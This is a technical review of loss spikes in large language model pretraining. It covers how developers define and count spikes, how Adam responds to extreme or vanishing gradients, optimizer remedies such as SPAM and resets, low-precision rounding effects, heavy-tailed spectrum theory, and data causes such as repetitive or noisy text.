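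Other developers report almost no spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) plots the loss at every step except at the start of training and in the final stage, and the plot shows one isolated spike. The three models in the Trinity report finished training with no loss spikes, the largest after 17 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), which describes a model unrelated to the K2 family above, reports none in 15.5 trillion tokens, though its unsmoothed plot also omits the very beginning of training.

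All three used Muon for most or all of their weights, whereas the K2-Horizon models used AdamW. Muon sets all singular values of each momentum matrix to roughly one before the update. DeepSeek-V4 also used Muon for most of its weights and still had spikes, so Muon alone does not prevent them. Kimi K2 needed a limit on its attention logits as well, because they had exploded in a smaller trial run with Muon.

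Serious training problems don't always show in the loss curve. During development of Step 3.5 Flash, the outputs of one or two experts in the last layers grew explosively while the training loss barely changed. The ratio of the largest expert output to the median did reveal the problem, and the developers recommend tracking it.

*Every FLOP Counts* attributes the loss spikes in the Ling team's 290-billion-parameter model to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, and sometimes to faulty hardware. Narrow spikes lasted a few steps, while wide ones could push benchmark scores close to random guessing. The team saw no more wide spikes after it introduced skipping, retrying and better control of the experts. The paper also describes wide spikes as causing surges in the gradient. If so, a large gradient near a spike can be either a cause or an effect of it.

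Spikes were common in the first very large models. *COPUS* (2026) recounts roughly 20 during the training of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. It also describes similar trouble in the logs of Meta's OPT, where engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting. In a 546-billion-parameter run described in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), the loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps, without any skipped batches.

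### Different definitions and selected runs

These counts are difficult to compare because developers define spikes differently.

| Source | What counts as a spike | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, analysis | Loss 5 robust standard deviations above the rolling median | 154 accepted and 222 erased in the largest model |
| *K2-Horizon*, automatic restart | Ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2 | Return to a checkpoint |
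| *Every FLOP Counts* | Narrow or wide, with no numerical limit | No wide spikes after countermeasures |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Visible on a plot of every step | 1 |
| *Kimi K2* | Visible on a plot of every step | 0 |

The definition of a spike matters even within one run. A single-step rise to 1.07 in the largest K2-Horizon model counts as a spike in the analysis but would not have triggered an automatic restart.

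Spike counts would also differ if the detector used the standard deviation instead of the median absolute deviation. One spike 100 times the size of a typical fluctuation more than triples the standard deviation of a 1,000-step window, so a second spike in that window would have to exceed about 17 typical fluctuations to cross a threshold of 5 standard deviations. The median absolute deviation would hardly change, so the K2 detector can still find small spikes that follow a large one.

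A rise of 0.06 is easy to miss on a plot of an entire run, so the K2 detector might find spikes even though a count by eye gave zero. But the median spike in phase 1 was a rise of about 0.2, which should be visible on an unsmoothed plot, so the contrast between K2-Horizon and Kimi K2 is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

Published runs are also a selected sample. The first attempts at the largest Trinity model had unstable routing between experts, and early experiments for Step 3.5 Flash had spikes from which the runs did not recover. The smooth final curves came after the developers fixed these problems. Even for a completed run, the loss curve usually omits training that the developers discarded. The K2 team reported 267 spikes in phase 1, of which only 83 were in the training it kept.

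## How does one extreme gradient become a loss spike under Adam?

Most of the large gradients in *K2-Horizon* and *OPEN-1B* did not lead to a loss spike. Much of the reason is that Adam's update rule limits how far one gradient can move a weight, so a spike requires more than a single huge gradient entry.

### One huge gradient, step by step

Take a weight whose gradients have long averaged about zero, with a root-mean-square size of s, so that m is close to 0 and v is close to s². At one step the gradient is G, many times larger than s, and then the gradients return to normal. Ignoring ε and the early bias corrections, the two averages at that step are

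```
m = (1 − β1) · G
v = β2 · s² + (1 − β2) · G²
```

If G is large enough, the second term of v swamps the first, and G cancels when Adam divides m by √v. After k more steps, m has shrunk by a factor of β1^k and √v by a factor of β2^(k/2), so the steps form a geometric series:

```
first step = η · (1 − β1) / √(1 − β2)
total      = first step / (1 − β1/√β2)
```

With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the first step is 3.2 times the learning rate and the total is about 32 times. Lowering β2 to 0.95 reduces these to 0.45 and about 6 times. The table gives the movement as a multiple of the learning rate for several sizes of G.

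| G ÷ s | First step, β2 = 0.999 | Total, β2 = 0.999 | First step, β2 = 0.95 | Total, β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.41 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 30 | 0.45 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 0.45 | 5.8 |

Beyond about 100 times the usual size, a larger gradient makes almost no difference, in contrast to SGD.

For comparison, a weight whose gradients are pure noise drifts by about √n learning rates in n steps. It would normally take about 1,000 steps to drift 32 learning rates and about 35 steps to drift 6. Less than a tenth of the movement caused by a huge gradient happens at the step where that gradient occurs. Momentum spreads most of the rest over the next 20 to 30 steps.

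The effect on v lasts much longer. A gradient 1,000 times the usual size makes √v about 32 times too large at β2 = 0.999 and 224 times too large at β2 = 0.95, and the weight's later updates shrink by the same factor. The excess in v falls by 63% every 1/(1 − β2) steps. It takes about 6,900 steps to fall to the normal level of v at β2 = 0.999 and about 210 at β2 = 0.95, and the weight barely changes for most of that time.

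*SPAM* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) illustrates this with simulated gradients that had a mean and variance of 0.1, plus one gradient of 10 at step 30. With β2 = 0.999, m recovered in about 50 steps, but v was still inflated when the simulation ended at step 200. A real model with 60 million parameters showed a similar pattern.

### What else a loss spike needs

A loss spike can occur when many entries of a weight matrix move together. If Adam trains a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with β2 = 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.0001, a huge gradient in just one entry moves that entry by about 0.0006 in total, which changes the matrix's top singular value by at most the same amount.

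Suppose every entry of a weight matrix receives a huge gradient at the same step. Adam moves all of them by the same distance, and only the signs differ. If the gradient comes from one badly predicted token, it is the outer product of two vectors, and so is its pattern of signs. The changes then reinforce each other, giving the update a singular value of 4,096 × 0.0006, or about 2.4. With the initialization used by Takase and colleagues, the weight matrix's own top singular value starts at about 1.3.

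This is an extreme case, because one token in a large batch will rarely dominate every entry of the gradient. But at β2 = 0.95, a gradient ten times its usual size, rather than 1,000 times, already produces more than 80% of the maximum movement.

Repeated gradient spikes can also add up. Ten consecutive equal spikes of the same sign would move a weight by about 110 learning rates at β2 = 0.999 and about 21 at β2 = 0.95. These movements are only three to four times the effect of one spike because each spike also raises v.

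An ordinary gradient can have the same effect as a huge one if v has become too small. When gradients nearly vanish for a while, √v halves about every 1,400 steps at β2 = 0.999 but every 27 steps at β2 = 0.95. After 180 steps without gradients at β2 = 0.95, √v would be 100 times too small, and the first normal gradient would act like one 100 times the usual size. Lowering β2 limits the damage from each spike, but it also makes √v shrink faster when gradients are small.

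*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that in a 187-million-parameter model, v stopped tracking the current gradients, which often became suddenly small before a spike. This can push Adam past a stability threshold without any extreme gradient, so it is a separate cause of loss spikes.

### Vanishing gradients and two-peaked updates

Molybog and colleagues at Meta propose a more detailed account, based on very small gradients, in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*. They trained four models with β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

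| Parameters | Layers | Batch size | Learning rate | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 2,048 | 0.0001 | None |
| 30 billion | 36 | 8,192 | 0.0001 | None |
| 65 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 0.00006 | Moderate |
| 546 billion | 108 | 65,536 | 0.00002 | Prominent |

Their theory concerns the ratio r = m/√v, which is Adam's update before the learning rate and ε come in. If a weight's gradients are independent from step to step, positive and negative ones largely cancel in m but not in v. Across a layer, r then follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 at β1 = 0.9. If each weight receives the same gradient g at every step, then m is g, √v is |g|, and r is always +1 or −1. The distribution across the layer has two peaks. (The paper puts them at ±0.92, but the standard Adam formula gives ±1.)

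Gradients need only be partly correlated to produce two peaks. If each gradient is a constant plus independent noise, the peaks separate when the constant exceeds roughly a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. Larger batches make this more likely by reducing the noise. The largest model's batch was 32 times the size of the smallest model's, which would cut the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 5.7 if its variance is finite.

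Molybog and colleagues suggest that a spike develops in these stages:

1. The early layers have learned useful features, and their gradients shrink far below ε.
2. Adam's denominator √v + ε is then almost equal to ε, so the updates are close to zero and the weights in those layers stop changing.
3. With fixed weights and a large batch, consecutive gradients become nearly identical, and r develops two peaks.
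4. The other layers keep changing until some batch gives the early layers a gradient above ε.
5. The whole group of weights suddenly makes updates of nearly full size. This raises the loss and causes still larger gradients at the next step.
6. The gradients begin to vary widely, r returns to a bell curve, and the loss usually recovers.

In an example of stages 4 and 5, a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ moves a weight by 0.01 times the learning rate per step. If the gradient jumps to 10⁻⁷, the next step moves the weight by 0.31 times the learning rate.

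The largest run fits several parts of this account. Around two of its spikes, the early layers had gradients orders of magnitude smaller than the later ones, and in four layers the gradient norm was well below ε. The early-layer gradients grew one step before the loss. Two-peaked distributions became more common as the larger models trained, and the team found none in the two models without spikes.

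However, the triggering gradient would have to be very extreme. In a square matrix of the largest model's width, a gradient norm of 10⁻⁸ means that a typical entry is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and it would have to grow about 20,000-fold to reach ε. The theory therefore requires very little noise at most steps and a very large gradient at a rare one.

The team's explanation of why the loss then rises is less convincing. It relies partly on the claim that a random vector in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the vector of its signs, so a two-peaked update would hardly point downhill. This is wrong for Gaussian entries, because the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is √(2/π), about 0.8. The claim could hold only if a tiny share of the entries made up most of the gradient.

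Training with sign-only updates doesn't always diverge, either. Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design*, trained models with 60 to 350 million parameters this way, without momentum. The models learned, though their perplexity was much worse than with Adam (54 against 30 for the smallest model). Damage therefore seems more likely to come from a sudden change in a layer that had long been frozen than from the two-peaked distribution of updates itself.

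The observations also do not establish that two-peaked updates cause spikes. The models differed in size, depth, batch size and learning rate. In the largest model, the distribution of r looked much the same at a step after the loss had recovered as at one where a spike had begun. The distribution could also switch between one peak and two without a prominent loss spike. The theory does not explain why the loss sometimes fails to recover.

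Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering ε, using smaller batches, or resetting the optimizer's averages when r develops two peaks. In initial high-precision experiments, tuning ε or resetting the averages prevented the two peaks, but they do not report whether either change prevented loss spikes.

Their account explains why skipping batches can work. They describe how Google's engineers restarted PaLM about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, after which the spike did not return. When the engineers later fed the skipped batches to the model, the loss did not spike. The spikes thus depended on the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the model and optimizer.

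### Gradient spikes in small language models

Huang and colleagues looked for gradient spikes in models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters during the first 1,000 steps of training on C4 and on SlimPajama, a cleaner dataset. They counted a spike when a weight's gradient was more than 50 times its average absolute size over those steps. None of the models had a severe loss spike, but the loss had frequent small bumps, which consistently came with gradient spikes, some up to 1,000 times the average.

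That maximum does not show how heavy the tail is, because one of 1,000 non-negative values can be at most 1,000 times their average. A weight reaches this limit if its gradient is nonzero at only one step, as happens in the input embedding of a token that appears in only one batch. In the 60-million-parameter model, about 91% of the spikes were in the embeddings, and rare tokens probably account for many of them.

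The normalization layers had by far the most spikes per weight, at 109. However, at most 19 of 1,000 values can be more than 50 times their average, so this count must use a lower threshold or a different average. All the spikes occurred during learning-rate warm-up, when gradients change quickly, so they may not be typical of later training.

In one run, Huang and colleagues found a bump in the loss at step 198 and gradient spikes at step 196 or 197 in most of the layers they sampled. This timing fits the idea that many weights have to move together, and also an instability that appears in the gradients before the loss.

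Huang and colleagues then set the spiked gradient entries to zero in a 60-million-parameter model to test whether the spikes do harm. The final perplexity improved, which suggests that gradient spikes slow learning. Because the test did not measure the number of loss bumps, it leaves open whether gradient spikes cause loss spikes.

### Clipping the spikes and resetting the averages

Huang and colleagues built an optimizer around these findings. SPAM, or Spike-Aware Adam with Momentum Reset, makes two changes to Adam:

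- **Clipping:** If g² is more than 5,000 times v, SPAM keeps the sign of g but reduces its size to √(5,000·v), or about 71·√v.
- **Resetting:** Every 500 steps, SPAM sets m and v to zero and then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps.

They trained models of four sizes on C4 with β2 = 0.999 and reported the following perplexities. The fourth column is for Adam with the norm of the whole gradient capped at 1.

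| Parameters | Training tokens | Adam | Adam with norm cap | SPAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.1 billion | 34.09 | 33.33 | 30.46 |
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 24.91 | 24.88 | 23.36 |
| 350 million | 6.4 billion | 18.77 | 18.51 | 17.42 |
| 1 billion | 11.6 billion | 16.13 | 15.22 | 14.66 |

SPAM did best at every size, although in the largest model the ordinary norm cap achieved about 60% of the improvement.

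In the worked example, clipping hardly limits how far a weight moves. A gradient clipped to 71 times the usual size still moves the weight by about 29 learning rates in total, compared with 32 for an arbitrarily large gradient. Clipping mainly helps by limiting the growth of v. A clipped gradient can raise v only sixfold, while an unclipped gradient 1,000 times the usual size would raise it about 1,000-fold.

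Other results suggest that removing gradient spikes explains only part of the improvement. Scaling up the embeddings, or normalizing them, greatly reduced the number of gradient spikes in the 60-million-parameter model. Yet perplexity fell only from 34.09 to 33.87 with scaling and 33.61 with normalization, while SPAM reached 30.46. Varying SPAM's clipping threshold between 500 and 10,000 also had little effect, giving perplexities from 30.46 to 30.82.

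Resets may also help by raising the effective learning rate. In the published pseudocode, the step counter does not restart at a reset, so the bias correction apparently does not restart either. If so, v would still be far too small when the warm-up ends 150 steps after a reset, making updates 2.7 times their normal size. They would still be 1.6 times their normal size just before the next reset. This would also explain why performance dropped sharply without the warm-up.

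Plain Adam may have needed a higher learning rate. Huang and colleagues tried rates up to 0.001, and that highest rate worked best for SPAM in the smallest model. Glentis and colleagues show an Adam run at 0.003 for a 130-million-parameter model, and report a perplexity of 23.13 for Adam at that size. This is slightly better than SPAM's 23.36, though Adam was trained on somewhat more data, according to the reported token counts.

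Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stable-SPAM*, found that SPAM's clipping reduced loss spikes in training with 4-bit numbers but did not fully prevent divergence. They suggest that all the entries in a gradient may grow together without any crossing the clipping threshold. For example, if every gradient in a layer became 50 times its usual size, SPAM would clip none of them, and at β2 = 0.999 every weight would move by about 2.7 times the learning rate in one step. Stable-SPAM, their successor to SPAM, therefore also rescales each layer's whole gradient according to its past norms.

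Glentis and colleagues independently compared Stable-SPAM with Adam, Muon and their own optimizer, SCALE, which normalizes the columns of each gradient matrix and uses momentum only in the last layer.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Adam | Stable-SPAM | Muon | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.4 billion | 30.05 | 28.77 | 28.86 | 30.81 |
| 130 million | 2.6 billion | 23.13 | 22.20 | 22.20 | 22.57 |
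| 350 million | 7.8 billion | 18.77 | 16.80 | 16.70 | 16.32 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 15.79 | 13.30 | 13.67 | 13.49 |

Stable-SPAM again beat Adam, by the widest margin in the largest model. But Muon did about as well as Stable-SPAM at every model size, and SCALE did at the two largest, though neither detects spikes or resets anything. Both normalize each update, which also limits the effect of a huge gradient. The comparison therefore supports controlling the size of updates, but not resets in particular.

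### Do resets repair spikes or rounding errors?

Resets can also help for a reason unrelated to extreme gradients. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) studies Adam with m and v stored in low precision. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. At β2 = 0.999, v can fall by at most 0.1% per step, which is less than half the gap to the next number, so v rounds back to its old value.

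They calculate that v stays unchanged at about 95% of steps, and their measurements in models with 60 million to 7 billion parameters closely matched the theory. With ordinary rounding, v can rise but never fall. A gradient spike would then slow a weight's updates until the next reset, instead of for a few thousand steps.

They separated the two explanations by changing only the precision of m and v in a 100-million-parameter model. The values in the table are validation losses. Stochastic rounding, in the last column, rounds up or down at random so that the result is right on average.

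| Storage of m and v | Ordinary rounding | With resets | With stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.155 | 3.161 | – |
| BF16 | 3.181 | 3.158 | 3.156 |
| 8-bit | 3.193 | 3.159 | 3.160 |
| 4-bit | 3.199 | 3.166 | 3.182 |

Resets helped only in low precision, and in 32-bit they did slightly worse than no resets. In BF16, better rounding alone gave the same benefit. If inflated values of v after gradient spikes were the main problem, resets should have helped in 32-bit too.

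This could explain much of SPAM's improvement. Huang and colleagues ran all their experiments in BF16, and they assumed that m and v were also in BF16 when they estimated memory use. Judging by its perplexities, SPAM lowered the loss by 0.06 at 130 million parameters and 0.07 at 350 million. Topollai and Choromanska trained models of 60 to 350 million parameters in BF16 and lowered the loss by 0.06 to 0.07 by combining resets with stochastic rounding, without clipping spikes.

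Their 32-bit comparison covers only one small model, so resets might still help in a run with more severe gradient spikes. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from resets when each weight matrix is a product of two thinner ones. There is less reason to expect a benefit in large runs with β2 = 0.95, where v can fall by up to 5% per step. That is far more than the gaps between adjacent BF16 values, and v recovers from a gradient spike much sooner than it would with a higher β2.

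## Can heavy-tailed data produce loss spikes by themselves?

Adam limits the damage that one extreme gradient can do, so spikes may not depend on extreme gradients. Ran Tian and Courtney Paquette, in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, produce spikes in a linear regression whose inputs contain no outliers. They attribute the spikes to "heavy-tailed" data, by which they mean data that vary far more along some directions than others.

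### A regression that spikes

Each input in their model has 20,000 coordinates, whose typical size falls as a power of their rank i. A fixed random matrix A mixes the coordinates into 1,024 features, and training adjusts one weight per feature:

```
x_i        = i^(−κ) · z_i        (each z_i is a standard Gaussian)
prediction = w · (A x)
loss       = ½ · (prediction − target)²
```

Here κ is the spectrum exponent. The variance of a coordinate falls twice as fast as its size, as i^(−2κ).

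Tian and Paquette trained the model for 1,000 steps with batches of 8 examples. With an exponent of 0.3, raising the learning rate eventually made the validation loss diverge, but never spike. With an exponent of 0.9, the loss spiked at learning rates just below those that made it diverge, under both SGD and Adam. Spikes in this model therefore require both a steep spectrum and a learning rate close to the point of divergence.

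The spikes in this regression come from random sampling. They are surprising because the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is constant. Full-batch gradient descent on a quadratic loss either converges or diverges, depending on whether the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. Rosenfeld and Risteski found spikes without gradient noise, but those depended on curvature that changed during training.

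### Why the exponent 0.5 matters

The loss is a sum over directions, and gradient noise makes each term fluctuate. These fluctuations largely cancel when many directions contribute similar amounts, so the loss stays close to its expected value, but if one direction dominates, the other terms are too small to cancel its fluctuations.

The following calculation illustrates the difference. It averages independent squared Gaussians, weighting each by the variance of its input coordinate, and gives the standard deviation of that average as a percentage of its mean.

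| Spectrum exponent | Share of variance in first coordinate | Fluctuation, 20,000 coordinates | Fluctuation, 1 million coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 79% | 79% |

The fluctuations vanish as the model grows when κ = 0.3 but stay the same size when κ = 0.9. They vanish only if the first coordinate's share of the variance shrinks to zero. This requires the sum of i^(−2κ) to grow without limit, which it does only when κ is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the expected loss still follows a smooth curve, but a single run can depart from it, however large the model is.

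Word frequencies lie exactly on this border. If every token has its own input coordinate, the mean square of that coordinate equals the token's frequency. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the i-th most common token falls as 1/i, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5.

### The learning-rate threshold

Gradient noise in a regression grows with the loss, because each example's gradient is proportional to its prediction error. The noise moves the weights away from the optimum, which raises the loss and creates more noise. Training diverges when this feedback sustains itself.

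Write hᵢ for the curvature along direction i, δᵢ for the distance from the optimum in that direction and L for the loss above its minimum. Each step multiplies δᵢ by 1 − ηhᵢ and adds noise whose variance is about η² · 2L·hᵢ/B. If L stayed constant, shrinking and noise would balance when

```
h_i · δ_i² = (2L/B) · η·h_i / (2 − η·h_i)
```

The sum of the left side over all directions is 2L. Dividing by 2L gives the threshold for η:

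```
(1/B) · Σ_i  η·h_i / (2 − η·h_i) = 1
```

Each unit of loss produces noise, and the left side is the amount of loss that this noise sustains. The formula assumes that B is much smaller than the square root of the number of features, which is 32 here.

If the random features preserve the variances of the leading coordinates, the threshold is about 0.12 for an exponent of 0.3 and about 1.75 for an exponent of 0.9. With an exponent of 0.3, no direction supplies more than about 1% of the feedback, while with 0.9, the first direction supplies almost 90%.

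When all d curvatures equal σ², the formula gives 2B/(σ²(d + B)). This is almost exactly the learning rate at which Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that the variance of the weights becomes infinite, so the spikes probably come from the repeated multiplication described earlier. With many equal directions, that mechanism produces heavy tails only in a very narrow range of learning rates. When the spectrum is steep, only one or two directions matter, and the range is wider.

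The formula is also slightly too high when one direction dominates. For one weight and a batch size of 1, it gives 1, but the exact value is 0.67. For the exponent of 0.9, a fuller calculation with Gaussian inputs gives about 1.6 instead of 1.75. So some learning rates just below the published threshold may already give the weights infinite variance.

### Gaussian noise is enough

Every coordinate of the data is Gaussian. In 1,000 batches of 8, the largest value of any one coordinate would typically be about 3.8 standard deviations from zero. At fixed weights, the noise in each gradient entry has finite moments of every order. The model therefore doesn't show that noise with infinite variance causes spikes.

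Tian and Paquette also simulated the regression with artificial gradients, drawing the noise at every step from a Gaussian whose variance followed the current loss. The simulation spiked in the same settings as the real regression. With batches of 64, the simulated loss exceeded a chosen level far more often than the real loss, at 36% to 38% of steps compared with 3.5%. Still, the simulation shows that noise without outliers at any given step can cause spikes if its size rises with the loss. Such noise would look heavy-tailed if pooled over the whole run.

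Word frequencies are a simpler explanation for the power-law spectra of language models than heavy-tailed weights. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) suggests that SGD produces heavy-tailed weights, which then give the features a power-law spectrum. This seems unlikely to explain the spectra of language models, since AdamW's weight decay prevents the weights from having a power-law tail.

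Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that random sampling can cause spikes even with a fixed, finite set of numbers as data. Their network has two linear layers, a batch size of 1 and a target of zero for every input. As long as its prediction is not too large, each step multiplies it by

```
1 − η · λ · s²
```

where s is the sampled input and λ measures the curvature. If the average logarithm of this factor's size is positive, a large spike is almost certain. If the average is negative but some inputs give a factor larger than 1 in size, a spike needs an unlucky run of those inputs. The chance that the prediction grows M-fold then falls roughly as M^(−ϑ), where ϑ is the exponent for which the average of |1 − ηλs²|^ϑ equals 1.

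This equation also gives the tail index of a repeatedly multiplied variable. If the factor is 0.4 or −1.4 with equal chance, ϑ is 1.74. The prediction then has roughly a 2% chance of growing tenfold, which would raise the loss a hundredfold. In the network, a large enough spike also reduces λ, which stops the growth and leaves the network in a flatter region of the loss. This can't happen in the regression, because its curvature never changes.

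### Simulating one transformer layer at a time

To connect their regression with language models, Tian and Paquette trained a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer on 25.5 billion tokens of C4. The run with β2 = 0.95 was smooth, but two runs on the same data with β2 = 0.999 and different starting weights both spiked. The text alone was therefore not enough to cause spikes.

They then simulated six feed-forward layers from the checkpoint at step 21,000:

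1. Approximate the loss as a quadratic function of one layer's weights, with all other weights fixed.
2. Measure the layer's average gradient, the size of its batch gradients, its total curvature and the spectrum of its inputs on 336 million validation tokens.
3. Draw artificial gradients with Gaussian noise that grows with the simulated loss, and pass them to AdamW without weight decay, starting from the saved optimizer state.
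4. Repeat for 1,500 steps, which takes about five seconds on an ordinary processor.

The simulated loss had clear bumps for both spiky runs and was smoother for the normal run. The bumps moved when the random seed changed, and only one of the two spiky runs actually spiked in the next 1,000 steps. The simulation can indicate that a checkpoint is vulnerable, but not when the loss will spike.

The quadratic model also does not capture most of the loss's behavior. In the real run, the second-order part of the change in loss jumped at the spike and stayed high, while the loss recovered. The first-order part varied on a scale about 20 times larger, in ways that a quadratic model of one layer cannot reproduce. Tian and Paquette suggest that higher-order terms and interactions between layers account for the difference.

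The spiky runs generally had steeper input spectra, especially in the lower layers. This agrees with the theory, but the steeper spectra could be a result of unstable training instead of its cause. All the runs used the same text, so β2 must have influenced the spectra, but Tian and Paquette do not establish how.

Their measurements also suggest that gradient noise matters even in large batches. Each batch held about 524,000 tokens, but the noise relative to the average gradient was comparable to that of a random-feature regression with a batch size of about 1. This was because the gradients of different tokens pointed in very different directions, so their average was small. Averaging reduced the mean square of the gradient by a factor only slightly smaller than the number of tokens. Gradients of tokens in the same sequence were therefore less correlated than one might expect, and the effective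 batch size may be closer to the number of tokens than to the number of sequences.

### A schedule for β2

Noise that builds up in the weights takes about 1/(ηh) steps to fade under SGD. Tian and Paquette propose that Adam's second-moment estimate v should average over roughly the square root of that time. Since Adam divides the learning rate by √v, their rule is

```
1 − β2 ≈ √( η · T / √N )
```

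where T is the average curvature per weight and N is the mean square of the batch gradient. As the learning rate falls, β2 should rise. They fitted a curve by hand to measurements from their runs, which took 1 − β2 from 0.018 to 0.008, so that v averaged over about 56 steps at first and 125 at the end.

| β2 | Final validation loss |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.4421 |
| 0.982 | 2.4405 |
| 0.992 | 2.4502 |
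| 0.982 rising to 0.992 | 2.4404 |

The run with a constant β2 of 0.992 spiked, and the one with 0.982 did not. A high β2 may therefore be safe late in training, when the learning rate is low, even if it causes spikes earlier. But the schedule beat the constant 0.982 by only 0.0001, which is too small to count as an improvement without repeated runs.

### Do particular batches cause spikes?

When Google's engineers replayed the batches from around PaLM's spikes, starting from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike again, which suggests that the texts alone did not cause the spikes. Tian and Paquette's two spiky runs are a cleaner comparison because they received the same batches in the same order but spiked at different steps. The validation loss surged too, so the spikes reflected damage to the model and not merely a difficult batch.

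In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues examined the losses of individual tokens. They used high learning rates to provoke short spikes in 162-million-parameter models whose normalization layers lacked the usual learnable scaling factors. During a spike, a small share of tokens had losses above 100, and these tokens accounted for most of the spike's height. If 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 100, they contribute 0.2 to the average loss.

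Masking tokens whose loss was extreme compared with the previous 256 steps removed the major spikes. Only 0.2% of tokens were masked, but the model consistently learned less well. If the plotted loss also excludes the masked tokens, that exclusion alone may explain part of the smoothing.

In one spike, the token with the highest loss was "ery", the ending of the word "Commandery", with a loss of 610. The model gave the unrelated ending "ible" a logit of 782. When Chen and colleagues replaced only the preceding token, "Command", with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7 and the largest logit to 95. Other replacements in the context had a similar effect. Nothing about the target token itself was extreme, and the researchers found no systematic pattern that a filter could use.

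The gradient of one token's loss with respect to the output logits never has a norm above √2, so a loss of 610 also does not imply an equally extreme gradient. The huge loss is better explained by huge logits.

They then tried skipping whole batches. Whenever a batch's loss was more than 7 standard deviations from its recent average, they discarded the batch and restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier. The loss soon spiked again. PaLM's engineers had more success restarting from about 100 steps before each spike, and the largest K2-Horizon run got past one group of spikes only after going back about 3,500 steps. A model may become vulnerable well before its loss spikes, in which case going back one or two steps restores an already vulnerable state.

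### Repetitive text

Some kinds of text make spikes more likely. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes frequent spikes in an earlier model, often preceded by large jumps in the gradient norm. The batches with spikes contained many long repetitions of the same short sequence of tokens.

A repeated sequence of tokens can produce an unusually large gradient because the gradients from its positions all point in a similar direction. If 8,192 gradients of equal length point the same way, their sum is about 90 times longer than if their directions were unrelated. The effect should shrink once the model has learned to continue the repetition.

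The same repetitive sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one, or stop causing one after the developers reshuffled the data. The developers also found repetitive sequences in batches that did not cause spikes. Ignoring the loss on these sequences removed many but not all of the gradient spikes, and the gradient norm still grew slowly over the run. They also filtered out documents in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times.

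The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly traces two spikes at the start of training to text with very little variety, such as one token filling the entire context. Later in the run, duplicate documents caused regular downward spikes in the loss.

### Training on random tokens

Adding meaningless text on purpose is a more direct test of whether bad data cause instability. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens added. No run collapsed, and the loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. They argue that the effect is small because the model can distinguish random text from ordinary text, so learning one interferes little with the other.

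Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, found much greater harm when they scattered random tokens through ordinary documents. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters for 20,000 steps and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. This excludes short spikes, so the study is about divergence rather than loss spikes in the usual sense. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

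| Change | Effect on the share of runs that diverged |
|---|---|
| Drawing the noise from 5 distinct tokens instead of 200,000 | Large increase |
| Using common or rare tokens as noise | Almost no difference |
| Inserting noise between words instead of overwriting them | Increase |
| Raising the noise from 30% to 70% of tokens (540 million parameters) | From none to all |
| Widening a 10-layer model fourfold | Little difference |
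| Deepening a model from 5 to 35 layers | Large increase |
| Using a mixture of experts | Little difference |

The seed made a large difference at intermediate noise levels. Of four example runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 15% noise, two diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one stayed smooth.

The deepest model, with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, diverged in 3 of 20 runs with only 5% noise and in none on clean text. If noise had no effect, all three divergences would still fall in the noisy group about 12% of the time. The overall trend with depth is more convincing than this one result, and it supports the claim that deeper models are less stable. It does not show whether their gradient noise has heavier tails.

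These results are hard to explain by rare tokens with high loss. At 55% noise, a model that has learned how often the noise occurs would have a loss of about 2.2 on each noise token if the noise is drawn from five tokens, and 12.8 if it is drawn from 200,000. The five-token noise causes more divergence despite its lower loss. How rare the noise tokens are in clean text also doesn't affect divergence, which counts against Zipf's law as the explanation here.

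Zhang and colleagues instead linked divergence to the attention logits, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Settings in which some runs diverged had maximum attention logits above about 1,800 at step 1,000. When they made training on clean text diverge by raising the learning rate, the threshold was about 4,000. They suggest using this difference to diagnose the cause of a divergence.

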